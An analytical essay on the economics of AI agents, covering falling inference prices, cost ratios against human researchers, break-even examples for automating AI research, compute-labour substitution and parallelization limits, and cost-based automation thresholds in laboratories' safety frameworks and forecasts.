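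| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Price records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The software result is the most relevant to agents but by far the least certain (a factor below 1 would mean that prices had risen). On the science questions, prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

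To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute roughly a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms. For the science questions, the full 5.3-fold fall splits into factors of about 3.2 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and 1.2 for competition.

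Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen. If the price of a unit of computing falls tenfold but the next gain in score takes a hundred times as much computing, the cost of the best result rises tenfold.

This finding gives Ord some support. A benchmark's questions stay the same, so a person's fee for answering them doesn't rise with each new model. If the best model costs ten times as much to run as its predecessor, the ratio of its cost to the person's also rises tenfold. The reanalysis avoids this effect by moving to longer tasks as models improve. A buyer with a fixed set of tasks could see the newest model's cost ratio rise, although a cheaper model would soon do those tasks equally well.

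How much of the progress came from higher spending depended on the benchmark. Holding the price constant cut the estimated rate of improvement by about half on the science questions, and by less than a fifth on mathematics and software repair. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the benchmark could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier. The software repair figure agrees with the capped horizons in METR's data, but it has a wide margin of error. Reasoning models, which use many more tokens per question, also arrived during this period, and that increase may not repeat.

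Falling prices also limit how long a very expensive ability stays out of reach. If an agent first manages a task at k times the human cost, and the price of that ability falls by a factor of f each year, it matches the human cost after

ln k / ln f years

At Ord's figure of $350 an hour, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as a person. With prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, an equally capable agent would reach the human rate in six to eight months and a tenth of it in about 1.5 to 2 years. For the delay to keep growing, as Ord predicts, each new generation would have to start at a higher multiple of the human cost than the one before.

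### Agents' costs in 2026

In more recent tests, the best result again cost much more than one nearly as good. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) measured inference costs on AI research and development tasks in June and July. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for the best of three attempts, 0.790, at $89.90 per attempt. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per attempt. Three attempts therefore cost about $270 with Opus 4.7 and $50 with GPT-5.5, a difference of $220 for a score 0.018 higher. Two Chinese models, LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored lower but cost only about $4 per attempt.

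A higher price can also buy reliability. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), 18 models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Including the cost of failures, each success cost $0.131 with GPT-5.4 and $0.475 with Claude Opus 5, or 3.6 times as much. Dividing each model's total cost by the number of tasks it passed all 20 times gives $6.80 and $13.30, a ratio of about two. These figures include all 20 trials of every task, so they are useful for comparing models but don't predict the cost of a reliable result. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by cost per success but second by cost per task passed every time. Cost per success can therefore understate the value of newer models to someone who can't tolerate failures.

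Language models are getting cheaper much faster in robotics. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports that the lowest average cost of completing one step of a task fell from $2.36 with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to $0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, released 55 days later. In the fitted trend, the cost halves every 23 days. That would be a fall of more than 50,000-fold in a year, so the rate can hardly last. The fastest model, GPT-6 Astra, was 11% faster than the next fastest but cost $4.51 per step, nearly twice July's lowest cost.

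Testers would need to know how long people take on the same tasks to turn any of these prices into cost ratios. METR has such times, but its horizon page doesn't publish dollar costs, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. Whether the ratio stays near 3% is therefore hardest to determine for the strongest agents. Timing people on much longer tasks would be expensive. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview recorded in September 2025, METR's David Rein estimated that timing people on the main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly more than a hundred thousand.

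Rein, who did not have exact figures, also said that METR's limit at the time was about 8 million tokens per run, which he thought was at least ten times cheaper than hiring a person for the longer tasks. At $150 an hour, a person would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour task, so by that estimate a run would cost at most $120. But Ord read the chart as giving GPT-5 a budget of $240 for a horizon of only two hours. Either the chart overstates GPT-5's cost, as Ord suspected, or METR allowed it more tokens than usual. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of large budgets.

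The speedrun illustrates this possibility. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated that the agents' expenditure horizons, beyond which people would have achieved more for the same money, were roughly $3,000 or less. This is consistent with the 3% figure because that figure comes from tasks with a clear finish, where an agent can stop as soon as it succeeds. Open-ended problems have no clear finish, so the cost ratio depends on when someone stops the agent.

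## When automating research pays for a laboratory

An AI laboratory pays for experiments as well as labour, so an agent that does a programming task for 3% of what a person costs is not necessarily the best use of its money. The laboratory should spend its next dollar on people, agents or experiments, whichever adds most to progress. If another $1,000 of agent time would add more than another $1,000 of processor time, it should move money from experiments to agents until another $1,000 of either would add the same amount.

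For a single task that a person or a machine could do, the rule is simpler. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the condition for using the machine as

(m · w) / (H · μ) ≥ 1

Here m is the output of a unit of machine time and μ is the price of that unit, while H is the output of an hour of a researcher's time and w is the hourly wage. The left side is the inverse of the cost ratio, so the condition holds when the machine costs no more than the person for the same output.

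### A break-even example

In a hypothetical example, a task takes a researcher 40 hours, which costs $6,000 at $150 an hour. An agent's attempt costs $180, and a researcher's two hours of checking add $300, for a total of $480. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success, or cost-of-pass with checking included, is $480/p. At a 50% success rate, that is $960. The agent breaks even at a success rate of 8% (480/6,000), and below that the researcher is cheaper.

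A laboratory that doesn't trust retries could try the agent once and give the task to a researcher if the agent fails. The break-even success rate is still 8%, but at a 50% success rate the task costs $3,480 on average, instead of $960 with retries.

The cost of experiments changes the result much more. If the work also needs $20,000 of processor time whoever does it, the total is $26,000 with the researcher and $20,960 with the agent, a saving of about 19%. An agent that cost nothing and never failed would save only 23%. With $2.6 million, the laboratory could complete 100 such projects using people, 124 using the agent, and 130 using the agent that cost nothing.

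The 19% figure applies if the laboratory can reject bad attempts before it pays for the experiments. If nobody can tell good attempts from bad ones until the experiments finish, each failure costs another $20,000, and the agent needs a 79% success rate to break even.

| Case | Researcher | Agent at 50% success | Agent's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiments | $6,000 | $960 | 84% |
| $20,000 of experiments, once | $26,000 | $20,960 | 19% |
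| $20,000 of experiments per attempt | $26,000 | $40,960 | None (58% more expensive) |
| $20,000 of experiments, once, at $640 an hour | $45,600 | $22,920 | 50% |

The last row uses Anthropic's average pay for both the researcher and the person who checks the agent's work. Automation saves more at a laboratory with highly paid staff, because labour makes up more of its costs. It saves less where chips are scarce, because this raises the true cost of experiments. In METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments already made up most of the agents' costs.

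### How far labour can replace experiments

The example fixes spending on experiments at $20,000, but a laboratory with cheap labour might need fewer experiments. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the wage rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, the cheapest way to produce the same output uses σ% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, and a large supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits progress.

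Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two into an amount of research effort:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research computing, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing. The table shows how F changes when labour grows and computing stays the same, with γ equal to one half and both inputs starting at 1.

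| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 | About 325 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They fitted

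ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is their wage and r is the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour and computing strong substitutes.

Their second specification replaces raw computing with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models:

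E = x · (research computing / training computing)

The factor x accounts for small experiments that predict full-size results. If an experiment a thousandth of the size works as well as a full one, x is 1,000. Because the largest models kept growing, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

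Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated computing prices, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and with data from 2020 onwards it was 1.49. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 makes labour and computing complements rather than substitutes. That difference matters less to a laboratory than it might seem, because at 0.89 a hundredfold increase in labour still raises research effort about sevenfold, and the eventual limit on effort is very far away.

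The second specification has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a news report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the method depends on seeing how that number changes. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

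A split from 2024 is also a poor guide to how laboratories divide their computing today, because they now run agents on the same chips. Agents already control part of the computing that Google DeepMind uses to develop its next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

If σ is below 1, agents that do all the thinking in AI research still can't produce runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, unless each discovery makes the next so much easier that a constant human staff would produce it too. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception fairly implausible.

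### Limits to parallel work

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips and cheap agents may struggle to use them all at once, because two research teams that find the same result are worth little more than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models ignore this limit on parallel research. They allow for diminishing returns, but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

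Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, identifies two bottlenecks. One is that experiments have to happen in order. If a project needs ten rounds, and each takes three days to run and four days to interpret, it lasts 70 days. Agents that interpreted the results instantly would reduce that to 30 days, a speedup of 2.3 times. Adding more agents wouldn't shorten the runs, though faster chips might. A plan that needed fewer rounds would also shorten the project.

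The other bottleneck is coordination. Agents in a large group have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Copies of one model have an advantage because they can share code, logs and context without years of training, but they tend to have the same biases. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic's agents soon settled on similar ideas unless people gave each one a different starting point.

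Trammell calls whatever overcomes these bottlenecks "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, it doesn't hold progress back. If it improves more slowly, an explosion in progress may come later, or automation may raise the rate of progress only once. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and thinks that switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time gain in coordination.

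Nobody has measured well the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Trammell suggests looking for it by giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period. A laboratory could also use the results to decide when to stop buying agents and spend the money on chips.

### Making better use of experiments

However, cheap labour may make each experiment worth more. With more labour for each experiment, a laboratory can drop weak ideas before testing them, find bugs before a long run starts and learn more from small trials. In the break-even example, if $1,000 of extra agent time cut the number of experiments needed by 30%, it would save a net $5,000, about as much as the laboratory saves by replacing the researcher.

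Better prediction from small experiments could matter even more. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, raising x from 100 to 1,000 has the same effect as running ten times as many near-frontier experiments, but requires no new chips. They treat x as fixed, which in effect assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If agents were better at this, rapid progress would be possible even under the pessimistic estimate of σ.

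So far, agents have a mixed record as experimenters. The best models in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests repeated experiments that gave borderline results before deciding, but the agents in Epoch AI's test wasted processor time on nearly identical runs.

Agents also appear weakest at pre-training research, where experiments tend to cost the most. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks contributed by about 60 researchers. The agent starts each task with a working baseline and is scored on how much of the gap between that baseline and the best possible result it closes. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall average, 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks.

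The pre-training figure may partly reflect the scoring. Some tasks treat zero loss as the best possible result, but no language model can reach it on ordinary text because the next word is not always predictable. An agent could match an expert and still close only a small part of the gap. To decide between agents and people, a laboratory would need to know what researchers score with the same budget.

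### Why a small bill can hide large value

A laboratory might try to judge how much agents contribute from how much it spends on them. Cunningham shows why this can mislead. Let V = f(E) be the value, in dollars, of what agents produce when the laboratory spends E on them. The laboratory chooses E to make f(E) − E as large as possible, so it stops when the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

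f′(E*) = 1

The elasticity of returns, with value in place of score, is

ε = f′(E) · E / f(E)

At the optimum f′ is 1, which leaves

ε = E* / V*

The ratio of spending to value therefore equals the elasticity. If 1% more spending would increase value by 0.05%, the laboratory should spend five cents on agents for each dollar of value they produce.

For example, the value of an agent's work might be 100,000 · (1 − e^(−E/1,000)) dollars, which rises fast and then flattens as spending E increases. Spending more on agents stops being worthwhile at E = 1,000 · ln 100, or about $4,600, when they have produced $99,000 of value. If the value of people's work is 445 · √E, its elasticity is always one half, and the laboratory should spend about $49,500 on people to get another $99,000. Agents would then account for less than 9% of the combined spending and half the value.

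Spending on agents can even fall as they become more useful. If the agent's price halved, the best budget would fall to about $2,650, while the value would rise slightly to $99,500. Someone who saw only the spending might wrongly conclude that the laboratory was losing interest in agents.

The result depends on the laboratory spending the optimal amount on agents. A laboratory that spends too much, perhaps because managers reward heavy use, will have a large bill and little extra value. If a tight budget makes a laboratory stop when its last dollar still brings in three dollars, the ratio of spending to value is a third of the elasticity, so the bill understates the value even more. Cunningham also assumes that the value from agents adds to the value from people, but when an agent tests a researcher's idea, there may be no sensible way to divide the credit.

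Jones's result seems to contradict Cunningham's because Jones describes the value of the next improvement in machines, whereas Cunningham describes the total value of the agents a laboratory already uses. In Jones's model, a 1% improvement in machines' productivity speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by machines' share of research spending. If that share is 9%, progress speeds up by only 0.09%.

A version of Jones's model with strong bottlenecks includes both effects. If machines do a share γ of the tasks at a fraction c of the human cost, the cost of a given amount of progress is proportional to

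(γ · √c + 1 − γ)²

When machines do half the tasks at 1% of the human cost, each dollar buys 3.3 times as much progress as before. The whole gain comes from the machines, although they account for only 9% of spending. Making the machines free would raise this only to 4 times, but having them do three quarters of the tasks at the same 1% would raise it to 9.5 times. As in the apple-picking model, a laboratory whose agents are already cheap gains more from agents that can do more of the tasks than from cheaper ones.

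Improvements in AI may bring both kinds of gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models them with two numbers, η and μ. When the level of technology rises by 1%, the research that AI does per unit of computing rises by η%, and the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by μ%. If μ were 0.5, doubling the level of technology would cut a human-only share of 40% to about 28%. The paper covers only AI replacing human thinking and leaves experiment computing for later work.

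### What laboratories report

Google's evidence from October 2026 suggests that automating parts of research doesn't necessarily speed up the whole process. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

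Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the safety report's can both be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI could be doing much of the work needed to keep progress at its usual pace. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the safety report.

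Anthropic appears to have sped up more. METR studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

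The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In the break-even example, where experiments cost $20,000 and labour $6,000, even free labour would let a laboratory run only 1.3 times as many projects on the same budget. If Anthropic doubled its pace, as METR estimates, then labour was a larger share of its costs than in the example, agents made its experiments more productive, or it bought more experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,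 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A faster pace also doesn't prove that automation saved money, since a company in a race may be willing to pay three times as much to go twice as fast.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that researchers' highest agent bills reached $23,000 a day. That is nearly four times OpenAI's average stock award per employee in 2025, which was $1.5 million, or about $6,000 per working day. At Anthropic's average pay of about $640 an hour, $23,000 would buy 36 hours of human work. A researcher who spends that much in a day therefore needs agents that do the work of four or five colleagues, or that bring a result forward by enough to be worth the extra cost.

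These are the largest bills, not typical ones, and they don't measure the agents' value. By Cunningham's formula, a $23,000 bill at the optimum would imply $115,000 of value if the elasticity were 0.2, but only about $26,000 if it were 0.9.

OpenAI's success rates are more useful for working out when agents save money. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Even with free tokens, an agent saves labour on a three-hour task only if a person can check each attempt in less than 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes. This limit doesn't depend on the wage as long as the checker earns as much as the researcher. Agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding on the software that runs models, so checking that code would have to take less than a quarter as long as writing it.

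GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent was a better opportunity for automation. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

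At METR's salary figure of $300,000, the engineer's time would cost about $88,000, so the agents cost more than he did. A team of five at the same salary would cost $1.5 million to $3 million over one to two years. The agents and the engineer together would cost 7% to 14% of that, not counting the colleagues who helped. But a rewrite starts with a working program that shows what the new one should do, and engineers can test the result without training a model. A laboratory can't expect the same ratio on research where most of the money goes into experiments.

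### Defining automation by its cost

Some safety rules and forecasts define automated research partly by its cost. An agent that could replace a research team at a thousand times the team's budget would be a scientific achievement, but few laboratories would use it widely.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of April 17, 2026) sets two levels for AI research. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, whatever the cost. For the automation level, Google recommends stronger security against theft of the model, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly build much more capable systems.

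An "all-inclusive" cost counts experiments, which makes the cost condition easier to meet on the most expensive research. In the break-even example, an agent that cost $12,000 in tokens and checking would be twice as expensive as the researcher's labour. With $20,000 of experiments added to each, the totals would be $32,000 and $26,000, a difference of 23%, which Google might well consider comparable. The phrase "any team" is less clear, since it could mean every team or just one.

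Google can use its own rate of progress, as well as tests of the model, as evidence for both levels. This is sensible for costs, because only Google knows what its teams and experiments cost, but it also means outsiders must rely on Google's judgement.

Anthropic's case shows how hard it can be to tell when a company has crossed a threshold based on pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

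The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set a much stricter cost condition than Google's. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that would let a company run 30 agents for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must also do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a person, so together the agents would do as much coding as 900 times as many engineers as the company has.

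For a company with 1,000 research engineers and a $10 billion computing budget, 5% is $500 million, which pays for 30,000 agents at about $16,700 a year each. Since each agent works 30 times as fast as a person, one engineer's yearly coding would cost about $560. A human engineer costs $300,000, so an agent that only matched the human cost would be more than 500 times too expensive to qualify.

The threshold also moves with the company's budget. If the company doubled its computing budget and kept the same number of engineers, agents could cost twice as much and still qualify, even if the model had not improved. The definition covers only coding, so a laboratory with a superhuman coder could still have to wait for its experiments to finish. The forecasters added a warning in December 2025 that their estimates rely substantially on intuitive judgement, and they have since switched to a somewhat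 weaker milestone, the "automated coder".
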